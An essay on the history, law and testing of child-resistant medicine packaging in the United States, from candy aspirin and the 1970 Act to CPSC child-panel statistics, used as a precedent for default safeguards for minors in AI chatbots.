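# Lessons from Child-Resistant Packaging for Default Safeguards for Minors in AI Products

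## Child-resistant packaging, its law, and protective defaults in AI products

Child-resistant packaging is packaging that most adults can open within a few minutes but most children under five cannot. The best-known example is the pill bottle whose cap comes off only if the user pushes down while turning it. In the United States, the Poison Prevention Packaging Act of 1970 (the 1970 Act) lets a federal regulator, now the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), require this packaging for specific household substances, including aspirin, most oral prescription drugs, turpentine and lighter fuel. The packages are not childproof, since some children do open them.

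The Act grew largely out of problems with one product, flavoured aspirin for children. Its history is relevant to a newer dispute about AI chatbots, in which parents and legislators want companies to turn on safeguards for minors by default.

### Candy aspirin and the first safety caps

In September 1947, the Memphis drug company Plough began selling St. Joseph Aspirin for Children, a bright orange, low-dose tablet that children liked to eat. *‘Candy Aspirin,’ Safety Caps, and the History of Children’s Drugs*, an excerpt in Bunk from nursing historian Cynthia Connolly's 2018 book, describes what followed. Plough's profits grew by double digits, in some years by as much as 50 percent. By 1951, preschool children made up 80 percent of aspirin deaths. Plough's advertisements did not mention keeping the bottle away from toddlers. Doses also varied by brand. A St. Joseph tablet held 1.25 grains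 of aspirin and a Bayer children's tablet held 2.5, so a parent who switched brands without reading the label could double the dose. In a 2018 conference abstract for the American Historical Association, Connolly writes that aspirin poisoning rates rose 500 percent within a few years.

Plough's executives denied that the product had a safety problem and argued that the remedy, if one was needed, was to educate parents. In May 1954, H. B. Solmson, the company's executive vice president, wrote to the American Academy of Pediatrics: "We do not know of a single instance wherein serious results have accrued". He acknowledged in the same sentence that several children had taken a whole bottle (Connolly, 2023, *A Case Study of Unintended Consequences*).

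Figures from the following decade are hard to reconcile with that letter. Palmisano (1981), in *Targeted Intervention in the Control of Accidental Drug Overdoses by Children*, reports that aspirin accounted for 25.8 percent of the cases that poison control centres sent to their national clearinghouse in 1966. For 1964–65, the clearinghouse counted 1,062 children up to age five hospitalised because of baby aspirin and 101 because of adult aspirin. More than four-fifths of the baby-aspirin patients were between two and four years old.

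Jay Arena, a paediatrician at Duke University, wanted the drug companies to change the bottle. Duke University Libraries quote his letter to fellow physicians, in which he wrote that a safety closure "could mean a saving of many small children's lives". An account of his research survives in the record of a congressional hearing, the House Committee on Interstate and Foreign Commerce's *Child-Resistant Packaging of Household Substances* (1970). Over three years Arena compared more than 14 safety closures with the ordinary screw cap. The best was a tight polyethylene cap with a ridge inside that gripped the tapered neck of the bottle. Plough used a version of it on St. Joseph aspirin, which the Duke archivists call the first pharmaceutical sold with a safety cap, and they date the first advertisements to 1958. (Solmson later told Congress that the company had adopted its first safety closure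 in 1954. Connolly's slides include a magazine advertisement for the cap from December 1958, which fits the Duke date better.)

The federal government was slow to act. In March 1966 President Lyndon Johnson asked Congress to limit the amount of children's aspirin in a retail package. The House Committee on Interstate and Foreign Commerce held hearings that year on bills covering children's aspirin and safety closures, but they did not lead to a closure requirement. In November the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) met the manufacturers, who agreed to sell at most 36 flavoured tablets per bottle from July 1967. The FDA had asked for 25, the limit Canada adopted. The meeting also led to a committee on standards for safety closures, and according to Solmson, a Plough employee headed it.

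### What the trials in Ontario and Tacoma found

The next cap came from Canada. Henri Breault, who directed the poison control centre in Windsor, Ontario, had seen ten years of parent education fail to keep small children out of medicine. In 1964 he founded an association of physicians, pharmacists and industry representatives to get a better container made. Tenenbein (2017) reports in *Child-resistant closure* that the group raised $1,500 in prize money for a design contest and received more than 200 entries. The winner, Peter Hedgewick, designed and made tools for the car-parts industry. In 1967 he patented his cap, the Palm N' Turn, which a person opens by pressing down with the palm while twisting.

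The Arizona Daily Star's *‘Child-Proof’ Drug Vial Is Introduced In Tucson* (1968) describes a press conference in Tucson where a four-year-old struggled to open the vial and failed. Several reporters also failed until a drugstore manager showed them how.

From January 1967, pharmacists in Essex County, around Windsor, dispensed tablets and capsules in child-resistant containers, using more than 2.25 million in three years. Forty-seven of those containers were involved in poisonings. In most of these cases, 37 in all, an adult had used the container improperly, and the children were two years old on average. In the other ten, the child had opened the cap, and the average age was four. The figures from Breault that reached Congress included no count of poisonings from before 1967, so on their own they cannot show how many the cap prevented.

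Robert Scherz, chief of paediatrics at Madigan General Hospital, an Army hospital in Tacoma, Washington, tested the Palm N' Turn in the laboratory and then in people's homes. He gave 200 children under five three kinds of container with candy inside, allowing three minutes for each try and up to two demonstrations if they failed. Of the 200, 176 opened the screw cap, including almost all of those over two. About two-thirds (131) opened the friction cap, 63 of them with their teeth. This was the current version of a "safety cap" that had been on the market for about a decade, and Bayer and St. Joseph were using the same kind on children's aspirin. Eight children opened the Palm N' Turn, seven of them only after a demonstration.

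Scherz then began a trial with real customers in February 1968, with empty Palm N' Turn vials taped to boxes of flavoured aspirin in the shops on two neighbouring bases, Fort Lewis and McChord Air Force Base. A sign on the shelf encouraged buyers to move the tablets into the vial but did not require it, and boxes without a vial stood on the same shelves. In the year before, the shops had sold about 12,800 boxes, and the hospital had treated 58 children who had swallowed aspirin from them, or one child for every 220 boxes. Over the next two years the shops sold 21,053 boxes with a vial attached. Scherz estimated that those boxes would have led to 96 ingestions at the old rate, but the hospital saw five.

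In three of the five cases, the parent had never moved the tablets. In the other two, a 19-month-old girl opened the vial with a random motion that she could not repeat in an hour of trying at the hospital, and a seven-year-old boy twisted the top until the vial broke.

This was not a randomised trial. Buyers picked their own box, and careful parents may have picked the one with the vial. The hospital's poisoning cases involving household products, which had no new cap, also fell from 62 in 1966–67 to 30 in 1967–68. Scherz thought that the new prescription vials, which the hospital had begun to use in May 1967, reminded parents of the danger each time they opened one, but this is a guess, and something else may have caused the drop. Still, the aspirin result is too large for these doubts to explain away entirely. Boxes sold without a vial in the same two years led to 17 ingestions from 5,744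 sales. At that rate, the boxes with a vial would have led to about 62 ingestions, twelve times the actual figure. Ingestions of flavoured aspirin bought elsewhere also did not fall in the trial's first year, when the hospital treated 40 such cases, compared with 33 the year before.

The prescription figures support the same conclusion. By February 1970 the hospital and the air base had dispensed 750,000 child-resistant vials. At the rate seen with the old snap-top vials, there would have been 149 poisonings. The doctors counted 17, of which 11 followed an adult lapse such as leaving the top loose or tipping tablets into a purse.

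Scherz reviewed the evidence for the House Committee on Interstate and Foreign Commerce and found little reason to think that teaching parents would have worked as well as child-resistant packaging. A study of 400 families found no difference in storage habits between homes where a child had been poisoned and homes where none had. Hospital admissions in Charleston County, South Carolina, fell by 23 to 29 percent during an education campaign in the early 1960s, but surveys there found no clear change in storage habits, so the reason for the fall is uncertain. Scherz also made surprise visits to the homes of twelve paediatricians with young children and found that only one kept all his medicines locked up.

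### What the 1970 Act requires

John Moss, the California congressman who chaired the hearings in June 1970, described the legislation as "substantially noncontroversial". Esther Peterson, a former White House adviser on consumer affairs, told his subcommittee she had heard two objections, that parents would trust the caps and relax their guard, and that old or arthritic people would be unable to open them. She dismissed both, but they persisted after the hearing.

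The bills covered children under six, and industry objected mainly to that age. Solmson, the Plough executive who in 1954 had known of no serious harm, now wrote that he did not object to the bill, but he called it a serious mistake to fix the age in the law and asked for "under five" if Congress insisted on one. He argued that poisonings clustered at four and below, and that five-year-olds were so much more dexterous that a cap to stop them would be very hard to design. The Act that became law on 30 December 1970 set the limit at under five.

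The Act calls a child-resistant package "special packaging", which the Code of Federal Regulations' *Poison Prevention Packaging* defines as packaging that children under five find "significantly difficult" to open but that "normal adults" can use properly without difficulty. The first requirement also covers packages from which a child cannot easily get a toxic or harmful amount within a reasonable time, so a package that gives a child a tablet or two can still qualify. The definition adds that special packaging need not stop every child. Glen Wegner of the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare had told Congress at the hearing that some children of unusual strength or ingenuity would always get in, and that a standard might have to accept a certain level of failure.

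Before requiring special packaging for a substance, the regulator must make two findings. The first is that, because of the way companies package the substance, children can get at it and suffer serious injury or illness. The second is that the special packaging is "technically feasible, practicable, and appropriate", in the words of the U.S. Code's *Special packaging standards*. According to the Consumer Product Safety Commission's guidance for businesses, this means that the technology exists or can be developed, manufacturers can use it on modern production lines, and the package protects the substance without interfering with its storage or use. The regulator must also consider the available medical and engineering data and the industry's manufacturing practices, and it must publish its reasons. A new standard normally takes effect between 180 days and a year after publication, and it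 applies only to goods packaged on or after its effective date.

This kind of rule-making has produced a long and specific list of products. Aspirin is first, with an exception for certain effervescent tablets. Furniture polish is included if it contains at least 10 percent petroleum distillates and is thin enough to run easily, since a child who swallows thin oil can draw it into the lungs. Acetaminophen is covered when a package contains more than one gram. Oral prescription drugs are covered as a class, with about two dozen exceptions, such as the nitroglycerin tablets that heart patients put under the tongue. Congress has sometimes added a product itself, as it did with liquid nicotine in 2016.

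At first these powers belonged to the Secretary of Health, Education, and Welfare, whose department included the FDA. In October 1972 Congress transferred them to the newly created CPSC, which still holds them.

### The two lawful opt-outs

An opt-out here means a lawful way to get the product without the safeguard. It differs from circumvention, which is defeating the safeguard in some other way, such as by leaving the cap loose. The 1970 Act contains two opt-outs, one for goods on the shop shelf and one for prescriptions, and the U.S. Code sets out their terms.

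For a product sold without a prescription, the manufacturer may offer only one size in an ordinary package. It must also sell the product in child-resistant packages, and the ordinary package must carry a conspicuous label reading "This package for households without young children". A package too small for that label may instead say "Package Not Child-Resistant". If the company does not supply the child-resistant version in popular sizes, the CPSC can, after a hearing, order it to sell the product only in child-resistant packaging. The CPSC's guidance excludes strong drain cleaners from this exception.

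For a prescription, the pharmacist may use an ordinary container only when the prescriber directs it in the order or the purchaser requests it.

A shopper can therefore buy aspirin in a plain bottle only if the manufacturer chooses to make one, while a customer at the pharmacy counter need only ask. The Act doesn't require either of them to prove a disability or show that no small child lives in the house.

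Congress wanted the opt-outs for people who could not manage the caps, whom the Act calls "elderly or handicapped persons". The Consumer Product Safety Commission's *Requirements for the Special Packaging of Household Substances* (1995) gives the same explanation. Wegner's testimony raised a second consideration, the risk to children. He warned that if a closure is too much trouble, people will leave it open or move the contents to another container, usually one without a proper label. This is a practical reason to let some adults opt out lawfully, because in a home without toddlers, a bottle with an ordinary cap and a warning is safer than an unmarked jar. But that bottle may still end up in a home with toddlers, or in a grandparent's handbag on a visit to one.

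### Performance standards and process requirements

The 1970 Act forbids the CPSC to prescribe specific package designs, such as Hedgewick's cap. The agency instead sets a performance standard, which specifies a measured result the product must reach and leaves the design to the maker. The official test for child-resistant packages counts how many people can open them. For example, at least 80 percent of the children must still have failed to open the package after ten minutes. A push-and-turn cap can pass, and so can a blister pack or a new design.

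A process requirement, by contrast, obliges a company to carry out steps, such as a risk assessment or an audit, without setting a result that the product must reach. If Congress had responded to candy aspirin that way, Plough would have had to write a report on the danger to toddlers, consult some paediatricians and file the report with the FDA. It could have done all this conscientiously and kept selling aspirin under a friction cap that two-thirds of small children could remove.

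However, process requirements have the advantage that a legislature can impose them before anyone knows how to measure the hazard, while a performance standard has to wait for a test. Peterson complained in 1970 that the FDA's closure committee, short of money and staff, had barely finished its first phase of work in almost four years. The wait was worthwhile because, with the eventual test, no inspector had to judge whether a company had been careful enough. The Consumer Product Safety Commission does not approve packages before they go on sale. Instead, the company that fills the package certifies that it complies, and anyone who follows the official procedure may run the test.

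### Chatbots, minors and protective defaults

Many teenagers use chatbots for company as well as for homework. Reed (2026), in *We Make Sure Kids’ Pajamas Are Safe. Why Not Their AI?*, writes that nearly three-quarters of American teenagers have used AI companions, chatbots that people talk to as they would to a friend or partner, and that more than half use them regularly. He alleges that too many of these conversations have led to emotional dependency, self-harm or even suicide. Sexual conversation with minors is another common complaint. Reed is an advocate who speaks for the children's media group Common Sense Media, and cause is much harder to establish than it was in 1965, when a doctor could usually tell whether a toddler had swallowed aspirin. Experts can disagree, case by case, about how much a chatbot contributed to a teenager's self-harm.

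Reed proposes independent testing and cites older product-safety rules in support. Within a decade of the CPSC's first fire tests on children's pajamas, he writes, deaths from burning children's clothes fell from one a week to two a year. After the testing company Underwriters Laboratories toughened its hairdryer standard in the early 1990s, electrocutions fell from an average of 13 a year to one in seven years. He also cites the crash-test ratings that US insurers publish for cars. His before-and-after figures have no comparison group, which makes them weaker in that respect than Scherz's, and his precedents mix legal requirements with private standards and published scores. Common Sense Media's new Youth AI Safety Institute, which he was announcing, will only evaluate products and publish results. Reed does not mention medicine bottles, though the doctor Lorne Garrettson wrote in 1977 that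 the way safety closures came into use could be a model for preventing other kinds of accidents. Medicine bottles are the closer precedent for chatbots because their caps have to keep children out and still let adults in, while flame-resistant pajamas protect children without getting in any adult's way.

The cap is also a protective default, meaning a safeguard that is on from the start and stays on unless someone entitled to turn it off does so. A chatbot's default might block sexual role-play on every minor's account until a parent changes the setting. Several states have begun to legislate on companion chatbots for minors. A regulator that wanted to specify, test and require such a default, as the CPSC does with a bottle cap, would face at least two difficulties. First, a chatbot company has to find out, or guess, which of its users are minors before it can treat them differently. A cap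 is equally stiff for everybody, and small children fail to open it because they lack the coordination or cannot read the instructions, so nobody has to check the customer's age. Second, AI companies change their models several times a year, while a cap stays the same from month to month, and CPSC staff advise manufacturers to retest it when they change the material or the way they make it.

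## The child panel test

The 1970 Act gave no figure for "significantly difficult". The FDA supplied one in November 1971, when it published a test in which children try to open the package. Perritt's *Protocol for the Evaluation of Poison Prevention Packaging* (1976) reports that a joint government-industry committee on safety closures drew up the first version, which the FDA modified. ISO's *Child-resistant packaging* (1989) says the United States was the first country to introduce a standard test of this kind.

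The CPSC revised the procedure in 1995 but kept most of it. The children are 42 to 51 months old, or about three and a half to four and a quarter years. Thirty percent are 42 to 44 months old, 40 percent are 45 to 48 months old, and 30 percent are 49 to 51 months old. Each age group must have nearly equal numbers of boys and girls.

### How a session runs

The Consumer Product Safety Commission's 1995 rule includes a script for testers. Before the session, an adult opens and closes each package once, out of the children's sight, because a package at home has usually been opened before. The tester or another adult then takes two children to a quiet, well-lit spot in a familiar place, such as their nursery school.

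The tester chats with the children to put them at ease, but may not call the test a game, say it is fun, set up a race or offer a reward. The tester gives each child an identical package and says, "Please try to open this for me."

The two children have five minutes to open their packages. They may stand up, get on the floor, and bang the package or pry at it. They may talk and watch each other, but neither may try to open the other's package. If a child gets bored or frustrated, the tester gently encourages another try. A child who still refuses holds the package in his or her lap until the other has finished. The pair stays in the results unless the refusing child disrupts the other, so a child who won't try counts in the package's favour. When a child opens the package, by whatever means, the tester says thank you and takes it away.

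If either child has not succeeded after five minutes, both put their packages aside and the tester says, "Watch me open my package." The tester holds a separate package about two feet away and opens it at normal speed, without exaggerating the movement or explaining it. Then, unless both children have already used their teeth, the tester tells them they can use their teeth if they want to. The children have another five minutes to try.

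At the end, the tester thanks the children and warns them never to open packages like this alone, because something inside might make them sick. No child tests more than two packages, and the two must be of different types.

### The pass marks, and the exception for blisters

At least 85 percent of the children must fail to open the package before the demonstration, and at least 80 percent must still not have opened it by the end of the ten minutes. In a panel of 200, this means up to 30 children can open it in the first five minutes and up to 40 in total. The package must also pass a separate test with adults.

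Blister cards and pouches, which the regulations call unit packaging, have their own rule because opening one blister gives a child only one tablet, while opening a bottle gives access to all of them. A child counts as having got into unit packaging on reaching the number of units that could cause serious injury or illness, or more than eight units, whichever is lower. The harmful number is based on a child weighing 25 pounds (11.4 kg). If three tablets could seriously harm a child of that weight, a child in the test counts as having got in at the third tablet. If it would take twenty, the child counts as having got in at the ninth. Unit packaging has to meet only the 80 percent mark.

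Testers count every unit from which the child has removed the product or could remove it. For example, a tooth hole counts if the tablet under it crumbles easily, because the child could suck out the powder, but it may not count if the tablet is hard. Regulators raised the original limit of five units to eight in 1973 after finding five too restrictive.

Some commenters on the 1995 rule wanted no test for blister packs, which they called inherently child-resistant because a child has to take the tablets out one by one. The CPSC replied that 80 to 90 percent of children could get at least one unit out of ordinary unit packs. For some drugs, one unit is enough to seriously harm a child. Rosanne Soloway of the American Association of Poison Control Centers had described children who suffered coma and brain damage after swallowing a single tablet.

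Packaging Strategies' *Revisiting the Poison Prevention Packaging Act*, a trade article, makes the opposite complaint. It calls the figure of eight arbitrary and objects that the figure applies to blisters but not to bottles. It adds that dozens of blister packs now meet the strictest rating, F-1, under which a child who reaches even one unit counts as a failure. Manufacturers aim for F-1 partly because a looser rating would require them to define how toxic their product is to a 25-pound child.

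### Testing in groups of fifty

Until 1996, every full test required 200 children, divided into ten narrow age groups. Perritt, who worked at a testing laboratory in New Jersey, listed the strict age and sex quotas and communication with nursery schools among the major problems of testing. The CPSC's revision reduced the ten age groups to three and let testers stop early when the result was clear.

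Testing now goes in groups of 50. After each group, the tester adds up all the openings so far and compares them with a table. The eCFR, the online edition of the federal regulations, gives these limits:

| Children tested so far | First 5 minutes: pass | Continue | Fail | Full 10 minutes: pass | Continue | Fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0–3 | 4–10 | 11+ | 0–5 | 6–14 | 15+ |
| 100 | 4–10 | 11–18 | 19+ | 6–15 | 16–24 | 25+ |
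| 150 | 11–18 | 19–25 | 26+ | 16–25 | 26–34 | 35+ |
| 200 | 19–30 | – | 31+ | 26–40 | – | 41+ |

The ten-minute limits are centered on a 20 percent opening rate, which would mean 10 openings from 50 children, 20 from 100 and 30 from 150. A package passes early if it has at least five fewer openings than the number for that panel size, and fails early if it has at least five more.

In a hypothetical test of a push-and-turn cap, five of the first 50 children open it in the five minutes before the demonstration, and nine have opened it by the end of the ten-minute test. Both numbers are in the "continue" range, so the tester needs another 50 children. After 100 children, the five-minute total of 9 is low enough to pass, but the ten-minute total of 18 is not. After 150, the totals are 15 and 27, with the same outcome. After 200, they are 21 and 37, and the cap passes, though it would have failed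 if four more children had opened it.

In the slide presentation *Poison Prevention Packaging Act Testing Issues*, CPSC staff members Smith and Barone (2005) told companies that a string of "continue" results like this one is acceptable as long as the package passes by the 200th child.

More child-resistant caps can pass the panel test with fewer children. Only 4 percent of the children in Scherz's laboratory trial opened the Palm N' Turn. His method differed from the official test, and some of his children were too young for an official panel. But if 4 percent of a panel could open a cap, it would have about a 99 percent chance of meeting the ten-minute mark with the first 50 children. The friction cap that two-thirds of his children removed would almost certainly fail with the first 50.

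### What a panel of 200 can tell apart

A pass does not prove that fewer than 20 percent of all children could open the package. It shows that at most 40 of these particular 200 did, and a different 200 might produce another result. The size of this uncertainty is easy to work out if every child has the same chance *p* of opening the package and no child affects another. The number of openings, *X*, then follows a binomial distribution, and the chance of meeting the ten-minute mark with a full panel is

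P(X ≤ 40) = Σ C(200, k) pᵏ (1 − p)²⁰⁰⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 0 to 40,

where C(200, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* children out of 200. For five true opening rates, this gives:

| True share of children who can open the package | Chance of 40 or fewer openings |
|---|---|
| 15% | 98% |
| 18% | 80% |
| 20% | 54% |
| 22% | 28% |
| 25% | 6% |

A panel is therefore good at separating a package that 15 percent of children can open from one that 25 percent can, but poor at separating packages close to the limit. A package exactly at the limit passes only slightly more than half the time, and one that 22 percent of children can open, which is just over the limit, still passes more than a quarter of the time.

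Stopping early hardly changes these odds. A package with a true rate of 25 percent still has about a 6 percent chance of meeting the ten-minute mark when the tester follows the table group by group. This agrees with the CPSC's 1995 expectation that the smaller groups would not change the results.

However, the assumption that no child affects another is doubtful. The two children in a pair can watch each other, so if one works out how to open the package, the other is more likely to open it too. Openings will therefore tend to come in twos, and results will vary more from panel to panel than in the figures above.

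Manufacturers have reason to design well below the limit, because a package at exactly 20 percent would fail almost half of its panels by chance. But a company that ran two separate panels would have about a 79 percent chance of passing at least one. This is a weakness in any system where companies arrange their own tests, and it would also affect a pass mark for a chatbot if the developer could run the test repeatedly and report the best result.

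### The disputes of 1990 to 1995

The CPSC proposed its revisions in October 1990, and the argument over them lasted almost five years. Most of it was about the plan to replace the adult panel with older people, but commenters also challenged the child test, including parts that had been in force for two decades.

Some critics of the test wanted younger children on the panel. They pointed out that two-year-olds were involved in almost half of the poisonings, so the test used children much older than the typical victim. If a package had to stop only two-year-olds, it could be easier for older adults to open. If the panel's ages stayed the same, these critics wanted a shorter test or lower pass marks.

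The CPSC answered that the Act protects every child under five, and that a test with two-year-olds would leave older children unprotected. It considered the existing test lenient enough. The panel already left out children aged 52 to 59 months, the most capable of those at risk, and a package could pass even if up to a fifth of the panel opened it.

The early figures from Essex County, Ontario, support the CPSC, because the youngest children there had mostly got into containers through an adult's lapse rather than by opening the cap. A weaker cap would have helped them only if adults closed it more reliably. That possibility was a serious point in the commenters' favour, and the CPSC responded by making the adult test harder to pass and leaving the child test unchanged.

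The sentence about teeth was also unpopular, especially with those who wanted easier rules for blister packs. The CPSC kept it because children use their teeth on packages at home but are less likely to in front of an adult they don't know. Scherz's friction cap trial had already shown how much this could matter.

Other commenters accepted the sentence but wanted it to come before the demonstration. They said that children who heard it just afterwards put the package straight into their mouths instead of copying the tester. The CPSC thought that if the demonstration came second, it might make the children forget about using their teeth. It considered a one-minute pause between the two but had no data on how that would affect the results. It decided not to make the test harder or easier without evidence of a need. It agreed that testers could tell the children afterwards not to put such things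 in their mouths again.

The proposal also limited how many children one tester could test and how many could come from one site. The final rule sets these limits at 30 and 20 percent of a group, so a group of 50 needs at least four testers and five sites. In its 1994 notice, the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) explained that it wanted more consistent results. Even with a script, a tester's manner can affect the results, for example in how warmly he or she encourages a bored child. Using several testers prevents one person's habits from deciding the outcome. The CPSC also made its standard instructions compulsory for consistency, though it had first planned to offer them as guidelines.

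Commenters asked to test children from different neighbourhoods at a central location, which would have been easier to organise. The CPSC refused because a child in a strange place might be upset at leaving a parent or distracted by a partner who was not a classmate. All the results from the previous twenty years came from familiar surroundings, and the commenters had no data showing that a change of location would make no difference.

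A smaller dispute concerned how tight the cap should be when the child receives it. Some commenters wanted testers to tighten caps to a specified torque, so that the tester's strength would not affect the result. The CPSC preferred ordinary closing by hand, arguing that a machine-tightened cap represents only the first opening, while most children find a bottle that somebody has already used.

Private companies can skip parental consent without having their test results rejected for that reason alone, even though the test procedure requires it. The FDA proposed in 1972 that testers must obtain informed consent, but the CPSC withdrew the proposal in 1979 because it considered general federal rules on human subjects sufficient. Those rules apply to the CPSC's own tests. When the agency put consent into the new procedure, commenters objected that it would reduce the supply of children and raise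 costs, and said that most child testing took place without it. Under the final rule, a parent or guardian "shall read and sign a consent form", but CPSC staff will not disregard other testers' results simply because they did not get consent.

Several of these objections reflected a fear that if older people could open the caps, more children could open them too. The CPSC had tested this before finishing the rule by giving children four types of reclosable package that had passed with people aged 60 to 75. All four types met the ten-minute standard.

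### Who runs the tests, and what happens to bad packages

Since anyone may run the test, the company that certifies a package can also test it. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC)'s *General Certificate of Conformity* explains that the certificate must be based on a test of each product or "a reasonable testing program". US law requires outside laboratories to test many children's products, but the CPSC points out that this requirement does not cover child-resistant packages because they are not intended for children.

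Smith and Barone advised companies to test the worst case by giving children the package in its easiest-to-open condition and adults the package in its hardest, including any wear that contributes to either. A package must keep working for as long as the product inside lasts, so a cap that resists children only when new does not comply. For packages that people open often, the official script includes a step in which four testers open and close every sample, typically ten times, before the children get it.

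Companies must also send the CPSC a sample of each type of child-resistant packaging they use. From 8 July 2026, importers of most regulated consumer products have to file their certificates electronically with US Customs and Border Protection, according to CPSC's *General Use Products*. But a certificate is only the company's own statement that it complied, and the main remedy for a bad package is to recall it after it has reached the shops.

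Recalls of this kind were frequent in 2026. In April, FOX 10 Phoenix's *More than 350k iron supplements recalled over violation of child-resistant packaging* (2026) reported the recall of about 356,140 units of iron supplements without a child-resistant seal. In June, CPSC's *Shield Line Recalls MedPride Baby Oil Bottles* (2026) announced the recall of about 8,420 bottles of baby oil, which can damage a child's lungs if swallowed. An inspector could see that both products lacked the required feature by looking at the bottle, but the CPSC would need to recruit its own panel to find out that 23 percent of children can open a particular cap.

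Performance problems are sometimes discovered. Food Poisoning Bulletin's *Cabinet Health Refillable Medicine Bottles Recalled* (2026) describes a plastic lid that loses its child resistance after repeated openings, though nobody had reported an injury.

### The international version

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) first published its test for reclosable packages, ISO 8317, in 1989. The current edition, *Child-resistant packaging* (2015), uses the same ages, two five-minute periods and pass marks of 85 and 80 percent as the American test. It also allows testing to stop early, using a chart instead of the American table.

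The ISO chart has an advantage over the American rule because it states its error rates. A package that only 10 percent of children can open in the first five minutes has a 5 percent chance of being rejected, and one that 20 percent can open has a 5 percent chance of being accepted. The American rule gives similar protection. With a full panel of 200, a package that 20 percent of children can open in the first five minutes has about a 4 percent chance of meeting the rule's five-minute requirement.

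The two differ more in supervision. ISO's first edition called for impartial, qualified supervisors and a responsible authority in each country to administer the testing, whereas the United States leaves the arrangements to the company. But the American rule still limits the share of child tests that one person may carry out, while ISO dropped its limit in the 2015 edition.

The first edition also expressed discomfort about using children at all. One aim of a common international test was to expose fewer children to "training", since taking part in a panel gives a child practice at opening dangerous packages. ISO called for work on a substitute "as a matter of some urgency". More than 25 years later, the 2015 edition still relied on child panels to approve a new design, though companies could use mechanical measurements to show that a minor change had not weakened an approved one.

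The CPSC does not normally accept ISO results, because of what it calls key differences in the test methods. It made an exception during the COVID-19 pandemic. Georges (2021), writing in a trade magazine, reports that testing firms told the agency in May 2020 that they had stopped work because they could not find participants or keep them at a safe distance. From June 2020 to June 2022, the CPSC accepted ISO and other foreign tests, as well as American tests done at a single site or with transparent screens between the children. Companies that used these alternatives had to send the CPSC their certificates and test data before distributing the product.

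### What the test leaves out

Each child is tested once, for ten minutes. At home, a child can go back to the same bottle every day for weeks and watch a parent open it each morning. A child who failed to open the package at the nursery school might learn how on the fifth day at home, which the test would not measure. Under the script, the tester may not ask a child who succeeds to open the package again, so there is no way to tell from the panel whether the child worked out the mechanism or was lucky.

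The panel also leaves out older siblings. Its oldest children are well under five, and a seven-year-old who can read "push down and turn" may open the bottle for a toddler. A panel could include older children, but a cap that stopped them would probably stop many adults as well.

The test's largest omission is adults who do not close the cap, because every package in the ordinary child test starts out properly closed. When neither visual nor mechanical checks can show whether adults have closed a package correctly, the CPSC uses an extra procedure in which children try to open the packages that the adult panel has just closed. If more than 20 percent of those packages come open, the excess counts against the adults' score. This procedure measures whether adults can close a package when a tester asks them to, but not whether they do so at home.

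## Child deaths before and after the packaging rules

In 1972, when the federal government first required child-resistant packaging for aspirin, 216 American children under five died of accidental poisoning by medicines or household chemicals. From 2006 to 2008, the average was 36 a year. CPSC staff compile these figures from death certificates, and Bragg (2025), in *Annual Report on Pediatric Poisoning Fatalities and Injuries*, takes the series up to 2023:

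| Year | Deaths of children under five | Deaths per million |
|---|---|---|
| 1972 | 216 | 12.64 |
| 1973 | 149 | 8.85 |
| 1975 | 114 | 7.07 |
| 1980 | 73 | 4.47 |
| 1990 | 49 | 2.60 |
| 2000 | 28 | 1.48 |
| 2008 | 34 | 1.62 |
| 2018 | 17 | 0.86 |
| 2021 | 59 | 3.13 |
| 2022 | 97 | 5.23 |
| 2023 | 90 | 4.87 |

The 2018 count was the lowest in the series, and the 2022 count was the highest since 1976. Most of the recent rise is in one category, narcotics and hallucinogens, which includes illegal drugs that packaging rules don't affect. *Pediatric Poisoning Fatalities From 1972 Through 2018* (Qin, 2020) lists 10 deaths in this category in 2018, and there were 66 in 2023. In *Statement of Commissioner Peter A. Feldman* (2024), Feldman, a CPSC commissioner, thought fentanyl was the likely cause.

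The children's ages also suggest that failed packages are not the main problem. In 2023 babies under one died at a higher rate than children aged one to four (7.06 per million against 4.33), although they made up only 6 percent of the young children treated for poisoning in emergency departments. Few babies can open a bottle of any kind. But deaths outside the narcotics category also rose, from 7 in 2018 to 24 in 2023, and Bragg cautions that without a detailed study of the death certificates, nobody can say how many of the deaths better packaging could have prevented.

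### Why the falling count is weak evidence

Between 1972 and 2018 the annual number of deaths fell by 199, and a third of that drop came in the first year. Child-resistant packaging cannot explain much of a drop that early, because the requirement for prescription drugs began only in 1974 and families still had old bottles at home. The series also starts in 1972, so it cannot show whether deaths were already falling or whether 1972 was an unusually bad year.

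Several other things changed over the same decades. Manufacturers had limited bottles of children's aspirin to 36 tablets since 1967. In the 1980s many parents stopped giving children aspirin after doctors linked it to Reye's syndrome, a rare and often fatal illness. Hospitals improved their treatment of poisoned children, and accidental deaths of all kinds became less common. The international system for classifying causes of death changed in 1979 and 1999, and CPSC staff advise caution when comparing figures from before and after the second change.

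A fair test of the caps therefore needs an estimate of how many children would have died without them.

### Estimates of deaths prevented

Gregory Rodgers, an economist at the CPSC, made such an estimate for prescription drugs. Rodgers (1996), in *The safety effects of child-resistant packaging for oral prescription drugs*, calculated the rate at which children under five died from swallowing these drugs in each year from 1964 to 1992. That gave him ten years of data before the 1974 requirement and nineteen years after it began. He then fitted a time-series regression, which in simplified form is:

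death rate in year *t* = *a* + *b* × (packaging requirement in force) + *c* × (prescription drug consumption) + *d* × (long-term safety trend) + error

The requirement term is 0 before 1974 and 1 afterwards. The coefficient *b* is the change in the death rate associated with the requirement, after adjusting for how many drugs people were taking and for the general improvement in safety.

Rodgers found 1.40 fewer deaths a year per million children than the model projected without the requirement, a reduction of about 45 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval was 0.85 to 1.95. With about 17 million children under five in the country, the estimate comes to roughly 24 fewer deaths a year, or about 460 from 1974 to 1992. The confidence interval puts that total between about 280 and 640.

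This is good evidence that the packaging saved lives, but it also shows that the raw count is a misleading measure of how many. Deaths from all the products in the CPSC series fell from 216 in 1972 to 42 in 1992, a drop of 174 a year. Rodgers attributes 24 fewer deaths a year to prescription packaging, about a seventh of that drop. Packaging for other products, such as turpentine and furniture polish, presumably prevented some of the rest, but his study did not cover them.

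The method's main weakness is that the requirement term picks up anything else that changed in the mid-1970s and is missing from the model. If hospitals became much better at saving poisoned children, faster in those years than safety improved in general, the estimated effect of the cap would include some children saved by treatment. But treatment probably doesn't explain the whole result, because Scherz's figures from Tacoma count children who swallowed prescription drugs, whether or not they became seriously ill. His count was 89 percent below the number expected with the old vials. A national effect half that size is plausible, since some customers ask for ordinary containers and some adults leave caps loose.

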